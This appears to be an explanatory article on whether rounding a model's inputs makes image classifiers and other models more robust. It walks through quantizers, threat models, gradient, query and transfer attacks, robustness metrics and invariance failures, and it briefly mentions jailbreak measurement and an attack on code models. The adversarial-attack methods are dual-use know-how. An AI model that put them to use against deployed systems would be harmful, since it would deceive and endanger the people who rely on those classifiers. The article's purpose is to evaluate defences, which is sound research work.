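# Does input quantization make machine-learning models more robust?

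## What is input quantization, and what is it meant to protect against?

Input quantization means rounding each number in a machine-learning model's input to one of a small set of allowed values before the model processes it. The numbers can be the pixel values of a photograph, the readings of a sensor or the entries in a table. Since at least 2017, researchers have proposed it as a way to make models robust with little extra computation. Robust here loosely means that a model keeps giving the right answer when something has disturbed its input. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures to sort new ones into classes such as "dog" or "truck".

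### Rounding a pixel

A greyscale image usually stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and dividing by 255 puts the value on a scale from 0 to 1. The function that does the rounding is the quantizer, and the values it can output are its levels. A uniform quantizer spaces its k levels evenly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

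T(x) = floor((k − 1)x + 0.5) / (k − 1)

where "floor" drops the fractional part of a number. Multiplying by k − 1 stretches the scale until the levels fall on whole numbers. Adding 0.5 and dropping the fraction then picks the nearest whole number, and the division shrinks the scale back. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, a paper that proposed coarse inputs as part of a defence, perform the same operation but count in bits: i bits give 2^i levels, so three bits give eight levels and one bit gives two.

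Take a light grey pixel with the stored value 180, which is 0.706 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Levels (k) | (k − 1)x + 0.5 | After floor | Output | Output on the 0–255 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 180.5 | 180 | 0.706 | 180 |
| 8 | 5.44 | 5 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | about 182 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1 | 1 | 255 |

With eight levels, the pixel's value hardly changes, but it now has the same output, 5/7, as the 36 other stored values from 164 to 200. With two levels, it turns white, as does every pixel with a stored value of 128 or more. The thresholds are the input values at which the output jumps from one level to the next. Two levels have a single threshold at 0.5, while eight levels have seven, and this pixel lies between the ones at 0.643 and 0.786.

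Quantizing an ordinary digital image to 256 levels doesn't change it, because the image file already stores each pixel as one of 256 values. Chen and colleagues therefore use k = 256 to label images without any discretization. Any claim that quantization helps is thus a comparison of coarser inputs with finer ones.

Colour images have three channels per pixel (red, green and blue), each with 256 possible values, which makes about 16.8 million possible colours. Reducing each channel to eight levels leaves 512 colours, and reducing it to two leaves eight. How much this visibly changes an image depends heavily on the image. Xu and colleagues found that handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images, look nearly the same in pure black and white. They saw no change in colour photographs at 16 levels per channel, but the photographs looked visibly worse to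 them below that.

### Codebooks, bins and thermometers

Levels need not be evenly spaced. A set of levels is called a codebook, and a quantizer that uses one replaces each value with the nearest entry. Chen and colleagues give a toy case in which even spacing fails. Each image is a single pixel, with values close to 0.6 in one class and close to 1 in the other. A codebook of 0 and 1 turns both classes into 1, so no classifier can tell them apart. A codebook of 0.6 and 1 has the same number of levels but keeps the classes separate.

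Chen and colleagues find such levels by counting pixel values. They take the most frequent value in the training images as the first level, discard every pixel within a chosen distance of it, take the most frequent value among those left, and repeat until they have k levels. They also use k-medoids, a clustering method that picks k existing pixels and tries to minimize the total distance from each pixel to its nearest pick. For colour images, each level is a whole colour, so "300 levels" means 300 colours in all, not 300 shades each of red, green and blue.

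Binning is quantization applied to a column in a table. A lender might replace each applicant's exact income with one of five brackets and feed the model the bracket's number or its midpoint. If the brackets are equally wide, this is uniform quantization. If each bracket instead holds a fifth of the applicants, the brackets are narrower where incomes are more common.

Thermometer encoding represents a level as a string of bits instead of a single number. Each bit records whether the input value exceeds one of a series of thresholds. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the value 0.7 exceeds the first three and becomes 1110. Some authors reverse the order of the bits, but *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) also puts the ones first, so 0.33 on a ten-level scale becomes three ones followed by seven zeros. Since 0.61 and 0.79 also become 1110, the code carries exactly as much information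 as rounding to five levels would. However, the model now has four separate inputs where it had one, and values further apart differ in more bits. For example, 0.5 becomes 1100, which differs from the code for 0.7 by one bit, while 0.1 becomes 0000, which differs by three. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method as a defence against deliberate attacks.

### The other meaning of "quantization"

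Engineers also use "quantization" to mean storing a trained model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits to make the model smaller and faster. They often round its activations too, which are the intermediate results that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The input may still be at full precision.

Studies of this second kind of quantization disagree about its effect on robustness. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) tested an image classifier that was right on 94.8% of unaltered test images and 39.3% of images altered by an attacker. Rounding its activations to four bits barely changed the first figure (93.9%) but reduced the second to 19.0%, which the paper attributes to small errors growing from layer to layer. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025), however, links low-precision weights to better robustness in language models that write code. In one example, an attack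 capitalised the "p" in "python" and added a "the" to the request; the original models then failed to produce correct code, but their quantized versions succeeded. Both papers could be cited in arguments about "quantization and robustness", but neither experiment involved rounding inputs, so they provide little evidence about whether that works.

### Noise, outliers and attackers

People have hoped that coarse inputs would help against three quite different kinds of disturbance.

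Random noise is the mildest disturbance that input quantization is meant to protect against. A camera in poor light adds a small error to every pixel, raising some values and lowering others. These errors don't depend on what the picture shows or which model will process it. Researchers imitate them by adding a random number from a fixed range to each pixel. *Defensive Quantization* classes this as the weakest form of attack, since it requires no knowledge of the data or the model.

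An outlier is a value far from the rest. For example, a heart-rate monitor whose contact slips might report 71, 72, 640, 71. In an image, a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white, so the nearest equivalent is salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of scattered black and white dots.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make the model get the answer wrong, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), mentions stop signs that a vision system classified as speed-limit signs, and describes an attack in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs to fool a classifier. Stickers make a large change to a small part of the scene, whereas most laboratory work studies changes to every pixel that are too slight for a person to notice. Images are the usual target,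 but NIST also lists attacks on models that work with tabular data in finance.

### How large a change, and how an attacker finds it

An attacker who may change anything can replace the stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign. Tests therefore set a budget, written ε, which is the largest perturbation allowed. There are two common ways to measure a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm (pronounced "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

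The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite order. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Changing only one pixel, by 0.9, gives a size of 0.9 in both norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows only the second.

Attack budgets are not always given on the same scale. Chen and colleagues allow attacks on MNIST an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, they allow 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about 0.03 on the first scale, or roughly a tenth of the MNIST budget. Both budgets apply to the image before rounding. The attacker submits an altered image z within distance ε of the original x, the quantizer turns it into T(z), and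 the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies T(z).

There are three main ways of finding such a z:

- An attacker with full access to the model can follow its gradients, which give, for each pixel, the direction of change that most increases the model's error. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in that direction in one go; projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each one.
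- An attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers can try many slightly different images and watch how the model's confidence scores move. According to NIST, recent methods of attacking through queries often need fewer than 1,000 of them, and some work even when the model returns nothing except its final label.
- An attacker can train a substitute model, find adversarial examples for that one by following its gradients, and send them to the real target. Different models tend to make related mistakes, so a good share of these examples transfer.

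In adversarial training, the best-known countermeasure, the developer repeatedly attacks the model as it trains and adds the resulting adversarial examples, correctly labeled, to its training. Xu and colleagues say this at least doubles training time, and NIST notes that it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training doesn't involve rounding, but researchers who study coarse inputs often combine the two. For instance, the thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 model that *Stochastic Substitute Training* attacked had also gone through adversarial training. A good score for such a model is little evidence that the encoding helps unless there is also a score for an adversarially trained model with ordinary inputs, so Chen and colleagues test models with and without adversarial training, each with and without rounding.

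### Why rounding might help

The argument for coarse inputs is that a model accepts far more distinct inputs than it needs. People can read black-and-white print, so most of the 256 shades of grey in a scanned digit are unnecessary for reading it. Xu and colleagues argue that the extra inputs mainly give an attacker more ways to alter an image, and that rounding removes some of them by merging many slightly different inputs into one. In the example above, if the quantizer has eight levels, an attacker who changes the pixel from 180 to 190 does not change what the model receives, which is 5/7 either way.

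*Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) makes the argument by counting possible images. For an MNIST-sized image, going from eight bits per pixel to one cuts the count from 2^6272 to 2^784. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) points out that if the original inputs already lie on the quantization levels, as strings of zeros and ones do, rounding completely removes any perturbation that moves every value by less than half the distance between levels.

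Input quantization is appealing partly because it is practical. A quantizer processes the input before it reaches the model, takes very little computation and can work without any retraining. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) propose such a defence for large general-purpose vision models, which many applications share and few users have the resources to retrain. Their method rounds each colour channel to a few levels and passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours, an old printing technique that preserves the average shade of an area.

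The idea is still used, including outside photography. In *QCLR*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) work with recordings of human movement stored as the coordinates of the body's joints. They round every coordinate to the nearest 0.1, which they say absorbs small adversarial perturbations and interrupts the gradients an attacker would follow. Their system also quantizes some internal features, so its overall results reflect both kinds of quantization.

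Rounding can remove an attacker's changes, but it can also erase differences that separate two classes, as with the one-pixel images at 0.6 and 1. Using fewer levels absorbs larger perturbations but discards more of the image, so anyone who proposes coarse inputs as a defense has to choose a number of levels that balances the two.

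## What must a claim of robustness state before it can be tested?

Only a test can show whether a given number of levels strikes that balance, and a claim such as "two levels make this classifier more robust" doesn't specify which test to run. Here is a testable version, with invented figures: "When an attacker knows the quantizer and the network and can change every raw pixel of an MNIST test image by up to 0.3, the two-level classifier keeps at least 70% accuracy, while the same network with 256 levels falls to 0%." This specifies the perturbation, the budget, what the attacker knows, the measure and the comparison model, and changing any one of them can reverse the result.

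The conditions about the attacker make up the threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a claim without a threat model is usually either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the whole image.

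Tests with random noise or outliers involve no attacker, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls for a parallel description of their operating conditions. For noise, this would mean stating the distribution and size of the errors, and for outliers, how many values are wrong and by how much.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Carlini and colleagues note that in malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

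What the attacker knows matters a great deal when inputs are quantized, because an attacker who ignores the rounding may waste the budget on changes that the rounding removes. Chen and colleagues distinguish three attackers. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, a grey-box attacker knows the network but not the quantizer in front of it, and a white-box attacker knows both. They test against the white-box attacker, the strongest of the three. Because other papers use these labels differently, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends listing what the attacker knows instead: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness at test time, and whether the attacker may query the model. By that paper's standard, a threat model is compelling only if the attacker has at least the architecture, the training algorithm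 and query access.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it through queries. Secret but fixed thresholds would probably fail the second condition, because an attacker could find them by slowly brightening one pixel and watching where the confidence scores jump.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues call tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". *Towards Safe World Models* applies the same rule in 2026, holding that a study that tries only a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients* points out that a defence has not increased robustness if it only makes finding an adversarial example take ten seconds instead of one.

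### Averages and worst cases

In the formulas below, x is a test input, y is its correct label, T is the quantizer, and F is the network that receives the quantizer's output. "Pr" is the share of test inputs for which the statement in brackets is true.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Pr[F(T(x)) = y] |
| Accuracy under random noise | Pr[F(T(x + δ)) = y], with δ drawn at random |
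| Robust accuracy | Pr[F(T(z)) = y for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε] |
| Certified accuracy | Pr[a proof exists that F(T(z)) = y for every z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε] |
| Retention | accuracy after perturbation ÷ clean accuracy |
| Attack success rate | successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks |
| Detection rate | adversarial inputs flagged ÷ all adversarial inputs |

Accuracy under noise is an average over random draws, whereas robust accuracy is a worst case, so an input counts as a failure if even one allowed change causes an error. Suppose that, for every test image, a classifier is wrong under one in a thousand of the allowed changes. Its accuracy is then about 99.9% under noise drawn evenly from the allowed changes, but its robust accuracy is 0%. If the noise always stays within the budget, robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under noise.

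More random testing doesn't close this gap. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it.

Detection rates apply to defences that reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. In network intrusion detection, the term means the share of malicious traffic that the classifier catches. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so the rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how accuracy on clean inputs falls as the detector gets stricter.

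### Why attacks give a ceiling and proofs give a floor

To measure robust accuracy exactly, a tester would have to check every allowed change to every test image. Moving each stored pixel value by at most one step already gives up to 3^784 versions of an MNIST digit. Testers therefore bracket the figure from both sides:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If an attack finds a z that the model gets wrong, the image is not robust. If it finds none, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed such a z. Accuracy under attack counts the image as a success in either case, so it can overestimate the share of robust images but cannot underestimate it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also states that failing to find an adversarial example does not prove robustness.

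Certified accuracy, by contrast, can underestimate robustness but not overestimate it. A certificate is a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the proof fails, the image may still be robust. Chen and colleagues compute such a certificate for rounded pixels.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, an attack leaves 600 correctly classified, and a proof establishes robustness for 450. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 45% and 60%. The uncertainty comes from the 150 images that have neither a known adversarial example nor a proof. A better attack can lower the upper bound, and a better proof can raise the lower bound. Both bounds apply only to these images, and Carlini and colleagues stress that a proof about one set of inputs guarantees nothing about any other.

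Using several attacks lowers the upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack, provided that the tester combines the results image by image. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 30 of them, with no overlap. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 40% against an attacker who can try both. Carlini and colleagues want papers to report the combined figure.

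AutoAttack is a popular package that combines four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it at several ℓ∞ budgets on 1,024 images. With a sample that small, chance alone can shift a result near 50% by about three percentage points either way. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) also uses AutoAttack as its main test, with 20-step and 100-step PGD to check whether the attack has converged. It tests ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets and reports accuracy on clean, attacked and corrupted images.

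A standard package such as AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack on a quantizer. Three of its four attacks follow gradients, and a quantizer's output is flat between thresholds, so the gradient through it is zero almost everywhere. A high score against AutoAttack could therefore reflect gradient masking, which *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes as a lack of useful gradients in a model that a more sophisticated attacker could still fool.

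Some limits on robust accuracy can be established without running an attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn any image solid grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so a claim of 90% robust accuracy at that budget must be wrong.

### Comparing two models

The comparison model should ideally differ only in the quantizer and face an equally strong attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* keeps the budget fixed across all methods it compares, because robust accuracy depends heavily on that budget.

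Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are easy to misread because the attacks differ in strength. A two-level network that they retrained on rounded images, without adversarial training, scores 46.4% under an attack that could change each value by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale. An adversarially trained network with ordinary inputs scores 45.5% under an attack that could change each value by up to 8.

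Even with equal budgets, the choice of measure can determine which model appears more robust. In the following invented example, the same attack runs on 1,000 images against a model with finely quantized inputs and a model with coarsely quantized ones. The attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| | Fine inputs | Coarse inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 950 | 700 |
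| Correct after the attack | 570 | 490 |
| Accuracy under attack | **57%** | 49% |
| Retention | 60% | **70%** |
| New errors ÷ images first classified correctly | 380/950 = 40% | **210/700 = 30%** |
| New errors ÷ all images | 380/1,000 = 38% | **210/1,000 = 21%** |
| All errors after the attack ÷ all images | **430/1,000 = 43%** | 510/1,000 = 51% |

The better figure in each row is in bold. The coarse model has better retention because it makes 250 more mistakes before the attack, and an image that a model already gets wrong cannot count as a loss. But the coarse model gives fewer correct answers both before and after the attack.

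A paper might call any of the last three rows the attack success rate. For the coarse model, they are 30%, 21% and 51%, and the last reverses the ranking. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack can count only if the model classified the original input correctly. Some count any change of answer, even from one wrong class to another. If a paper reports only a success rate, the reader also needs its denominator and the clean accuracy to work out how many answers were still right after the attack.

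The same reversal occurs in real results. Chen and colleagues attacked a network trained on ImageNet photographs without adversarial training. With 256 levels, its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 27.5%. With two levels, it fell from 50.8% to 24.4%. The two-level version has higher retention (48% against 29%) but lower accuracy under attack. The attack took only one step, with a budget of 1 on the 0–255 scale, so both accuracies under attack may be well above the true robust accuracy.

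"Retention" has another meaning in work on models that can abstain from classifying an input. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, "retention curves" plot accuracy against the share of inputs that the model classifies, without dividing by clean accuracy.

The problem extends beyond images to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two jailbreak success rates are comparable if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and if both measurements are valid. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. In their framework, the success rate of a single attempt is a different quantity from the success rate of the best of many attempts. Image attacks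 have a similar problem, since PGD can start from one random point or from ten, and each extra start gives the attacker another chance.

### Changing the raw input or the encoded one

A budget must also say where the perturbation enters. Chen and colleagues' budgets, as mentioned, apply before rounding:

F(T(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An attacker who can reach the data after the quantizer faces a different calculation:

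F(T(x) + η), with ‖η‖ ≤ ε′

In the earlier thermometer example, 0.7 becomes 1110, and the nearest thresholds are 0.6 and 0.8. An attacker who may change the raw value by 0.05 cannot reach either threshold, so the code stays the same and the attack fails. An attacker who may flip one bit of the code can produce 1100, which stands for a value between 0.4 and 0.6, or 0110, which no raw value gives and which the network never saw in training. The quantizer does not protect against either flip, because both happen after it has run.

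Budgets on the raw pixels and on the encoded input use different units. On the encoded input, any bit flip has an ℓ∞ size of 1, so a budget of 0.3 allows no flips and a budget of 1 allows all of them. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the number of changed values (ℓ0) may be a better measure for binary inputs. Converting a result such as "robust to two flipped bits" into a raw pixel budget requires knowing how far each pixel value lies from its thresholds.

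The realistic threat depends on the system. If a camera sends full-precision images to a server that rounds them, someone who alters the scene can change only the raw input. If the camera does the rounding and an attacker can tamper with the connection, the encoded budget applies. The same distinction matters for tabular data. If a lender converts stated incomes into brackets, small exaggerations that don't cross a threshold have no effect, but applicants who choose their own bracket can pick a higher one. Carlini and colleagues say that image researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker directly controls the values the model receives.

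### Models that change their answers too little

A quantizer with one level turns every input into the same value, so the network behind it always gives the same answer, and no attack can change it. Retention is 100%, and the attack success rate among images first classified correctly is zero. With ten equally common classes, however, clean accuracy is 10%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a constant classifier like this one to argue that tests must measure accuracy, sensitivity to irrelevant changes, and failure to react to relevant ones.

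Robust accuracy exposes the constant classifier, because it cannot exceed clean accuracy. It misses a less obvious failure, in which a perturbation changes the true class of an image and the model keeps its old answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such an image an invariance adversarial example. If f is the whole classifier and O(x) is the class that people would assign to x, the altered image x* satisfies

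f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

and people must still recognize x* as a member of some class. The formula for robust accuracy compares the model's answer on the altered image with y, the label of the original. If a 3 has become a 5 and the model still answers "3", the formula counts that as correct.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, an earlier paper, showed how much of an image a network can ignore. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run in reverse, from output to image. They combined the part of one picture's output that determines its class with the unused part of another's, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second picture, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The changes had no size limit, so the experiment did not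 show whether the problem also occurs within the budgets that robustness tests use.

The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues describes an MNIST classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so this classifier resists almost any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.5. But a change within that budget can add a stroke with a brightness of 0.49, which a person can plainly see and the rounding erases. The paper shows a 1 and a 4 that become identical once rounded, so retraining the network cannot help it tell them apart.

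To find out how common such cases are, the 2019 paper and Tramèr and colleagues both attacked 100 MNIST test images without using any particular classifier. For each image, their program rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits from other classes until it found a close match. It then altered the test image to look more like that match, either by changing few pixels (26 on average in the successful cases) or by changing each pixel by up to 0.3. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered ones.

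Both papers report that people switched to a new label for 55% of the images with few changed pixels and 21% of the images with a budget of 0.3. These counts are somewhat uncertain, because the text of the 2019 paper mentions agreement on a new label for only 48 and 14 images. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a budget of 0.4, which changed the label for 37% of images. When one author edited 50 digits by hand within that budget, the figure rose to 88%.

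Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the images whose label had changed. One of them, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), has a version, Binary-ABS, that rounds its input to black and white. Comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of a two-level quantizer.

| Model | Accuracy under ordinary attack, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people on changed digits, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy under ordinary attack, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people on changed digits, ε = 0.4 |
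|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

Rounding made the model agree with people less often on the digits that had really changed class, although by the usual measure it looks like a large improvement at either budget. The samples are small, though. At 0.3 there were about 21 changed digits, so the gap between ABS and Binary-ABS is three images. The undefended network's lead at that budget also depends on which network is the baseline, since the one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on none of the changed digits. The results at 0.4 are stronger evidence, because the undefended network agreed with people on 19 of about 37 changed digits and Binary-ABS agreed on three.

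Even a proof of robustness does not rule out this failure. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. The model gave the original label for 96% of their 100 altered images at that budget, which is consistent with the certificate. But it agreed with human labels on only 63% of the altered images (the paper's introduction says 60%) and on only 12% of the 50 hand-edited digits. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same even when the alteration changes the correct label.

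A smaller budget reduces the problem, but no single budget is right for every image. Tramèr and colleagues show that a photograph of a goldfinch can be the same ℓ2 distance from a copy with imperceptible noise as from a copy in which a pineapple has replaced the bird. They also prove that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, by giving each image the label of the nearest example.

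Their experiments cover only handwritten digits, for which researchers test unusually large budgets. For colour photographs, they cite earlier work in which changes of 32 on the 0–255 scale could turn an image of one CIFAR-10 class into another. The largest budget that Chen and colleagues use on CIFAR-10 is a quarter of that, so invariance is less likely to distort those results than MNIST results at budgets of 0.3 or 0.4.

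## What does rounding do to a perturbation?

A perturbation budget limits the change to the raw input, but the network receives the rounded input. Rounding can erase a perturbation or make it many times larger, depending on how far the clean value lies from the nearest threshold.

### One value

Suppose neighbouring levels are Δ ("delta") apart. Each threshold is halfway between two levels, so a clean value exactly on a level is Δ/2 away from the nearest threshold. Any perturbation smaller than Δ/2 leaves the value on the same side of every threshold, so the quantizer returns the original level. This is the half-step guarantee. With k evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, Δ equals 1/(k − 1). Five levels give Δ = 0.25, so a clean value of 0.5 still rounds to 0.5 after any change smaller than 0.125.

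A value between two levels can move less in one direction than in the other before its output changes. With eight levels, a light grey pixel with the stored value 180 can fall by 16 or rise by 20 before that happens. A pixel with the stored value 200 comes out as about 182, but if it rises to 201, it comes out as about 219. Rounding therefore turns a change of 1, which nobody could see, into a change of about 36 in the network's input.

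Rounding moves the clean value and the perturbed value by at most Δ/2 each, so a raw change of n reaches the network as a change between n − Δ and n + Δ. *Time for dithering* (Jacques and Cambareri, 2016), a mathematical study of how rounding distorts the distances between data points, starts from the same bound. It also shows that ordinary rounding cannot avoid the worst case, because two values on opposite sides of a threshold end up a full step apart, however close they were.

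### Inputs that already lie on the levels

The half-step guarantee is of little use for photographs. With 256 levels, every stored pixel lies on a level, but Δ is a single grey level, so the guarantee covers only changes of less than half a grey level, which an ordinary image file cannot store. With eight levels, Δ is large enough to matter, but most of the 256 possible pixel values lie between levels, where the guarantee does not hold.

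The guarantee applies to inputs made of zeros and ones, which lie on two levels with Δ = 1. *Quantum Parity Representations* uses this for classifiers built on parity features. Each feature equals +1 if an even number of bits in a chosen set of input bits are ones, and −1 if an odd number are. Quantum circuits help choose the sets during training, but the finished classifier for binary inputs runs on an ordinary computer. The paper tested several models against the fast gradient sign method. Parity models without rounding could lose accuracy sharply. When the model first rounded each perturbed input back to 0 or 1, its accuracy stayed exactly the same as on clean inputs at budgets up to 0.3, but dropped sharply at 0.5, where the guarantee ends.

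The paper correctly calls this "a property of the inference interface", meaning the form in which the finished model accepts its inputs, and does not claim that the learned features resist all attacks. Any classifier behind the same rounding step would show the same flat line, including the logistic regression that the paper uses for comparison, and no attack within those budgets could have done better. The guarantee also doesn't cover flipping a bit, the most natural way to tamper with binary data.

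### The average over many values

Most inputs do not lie on the levels, so a typical case needs an average. The derivation that follows is the author's own calculation.

Call the stretch between two neighbouring thresholds a cell, and assume that the clean values lie evenly across the cells. Now raise every value by the same amount n, which is smaller than Δ. A value changes its level only if it started within n of the threshold above it. Each cell is Δ wide, so this happens to a share n/Δ of the values. Those values jump by Δ, and all the others stay where they were:

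mean absolute change = (n/Δ) × Δ = n

mean squared change = (n/Δ) × Δ² = Δn

A downward shift gives the same results with |n| in place of n. Without rounding, the mean absolute change would also be |n|, but the mean squared change would be n² instead of Δ|n|. So rounding doesn't affect the mean absolute change, but it increases the mean squared change because Δ is larger than |n|.

With Δ = 0.25 and n = 0.05, one value in five jumps by 0.25 and the other four do not move, so the mean change is still 0.05. The mean squared change is 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, compared with 0.0025 without rounding, and the root-mean-square change rises from 0.05 to about 0.11. For an MNIST-sized image of 784 pixels, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation grows from 1.4 to about 3.1. If all the pixels had started exactly on quantization levels, rounding would have removed the perturbation.

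If a larger shift n is m whole steps plus a remainder r, every value moves by m steps and a fraction r/Δ of them move by one more. The mean absolute change is again n, and the mean squared change is n² + r(Δ − r). So for evenly spread values, rounding increases the mean squared size of a uniform shift, unless the shift is a whole number of steps, in which case the size stays the same.

Jacques and Cambareri report the same mean absolute change in a different setting. Instead of assuming that the data lie evenly, they add one random offset to both the clean and the changed value before rounding, so that the pair falls at a random position within a cell. The expected distance after rounding then equals the original distance. (Adding noise before rounding is also a proposed defence, which raises separate questions.)

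An analogy in *A Quantized Johnson Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jacques, 2013) helps explain why the squared change behaves differently. In 1733, the naturalist Buffon asked how likely a needle dropped on a floor is to cross a joint between the boards. Here the joints are the thresholds, and the needle stretches from the clean value to the perturbed one. A needle shorter than the width of a board crosses either 0 joints or 1, and squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged. The average squared number of crossings therefore grows in proportion to the needle's length rather than to its square.

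### Which models benefit from fewer, larger changes?

For evenly spread data, rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones. It therefore helps only if the data lie away from the thresholds, or if the model tolerates rare large changes better than frequent small ones.

For some models, rounding makes no difference on average. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To raise the score, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If ε is well below Δ, rounding blocks most of these moves, but a share ε/Δ of the values jumps by Δ instead. By the calculation above, the average effect on the score is the same as without rounding.

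Rounding hurts a model that compares images by Euclidean distance, because that distance squares each change and so gives large jumps more weight. A model that takes the median of each small patch of pixels could benefit, since one jump among five pixels may not change the median. But this works only if the jumps are scattered. In a patch of uniform grey, all the pixels are equally far from the rounding threshold, so they jump together or not at all.

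Under an ℓ2 budget, rounding can even help the attacker. An attacker who knows the thresholds can ignore values far from a threshold and use the whole budget on those that need only a slight push. Consider a linear model whose weights all have size 1, a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 evenly spread values, eight levels and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (again the author's calculation). Without rounding, the best attack moves every value by √(0.25/3,072) ≈ 0.009. With rounding, the best attack pushes every value that lies within some distance t of a threshold in the useful direction across that threshold. Averaged over all values, this uses t³/(3Δ) of the squared budget and shifts the score by t per value. Setting t³/(3Δ) equal to 0.25/3,072 gives t ≈ 0.033, so the attack shifts the score more than three times as far as without rounding.

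These results rule out the general argument that rounding must weaken a perturbation because it discards fine detail. They do not predict the accuracy of any actual classifier, because neural networks are not linear models and real pixel values are not evenly spread.

### Counting the thresholds within reach

For a particular input, nobody needs to assume an even spread, because the thresholds within the attacker's reach can simply be counted. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, call this count the threshold exposure of the input x at budget ε:

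H_ε(x) = the number of pairs (j, τ) with |x_j − τ| ≤ ε

Here x_j is one of the input values and τ is one of the thresholds that apply to it.

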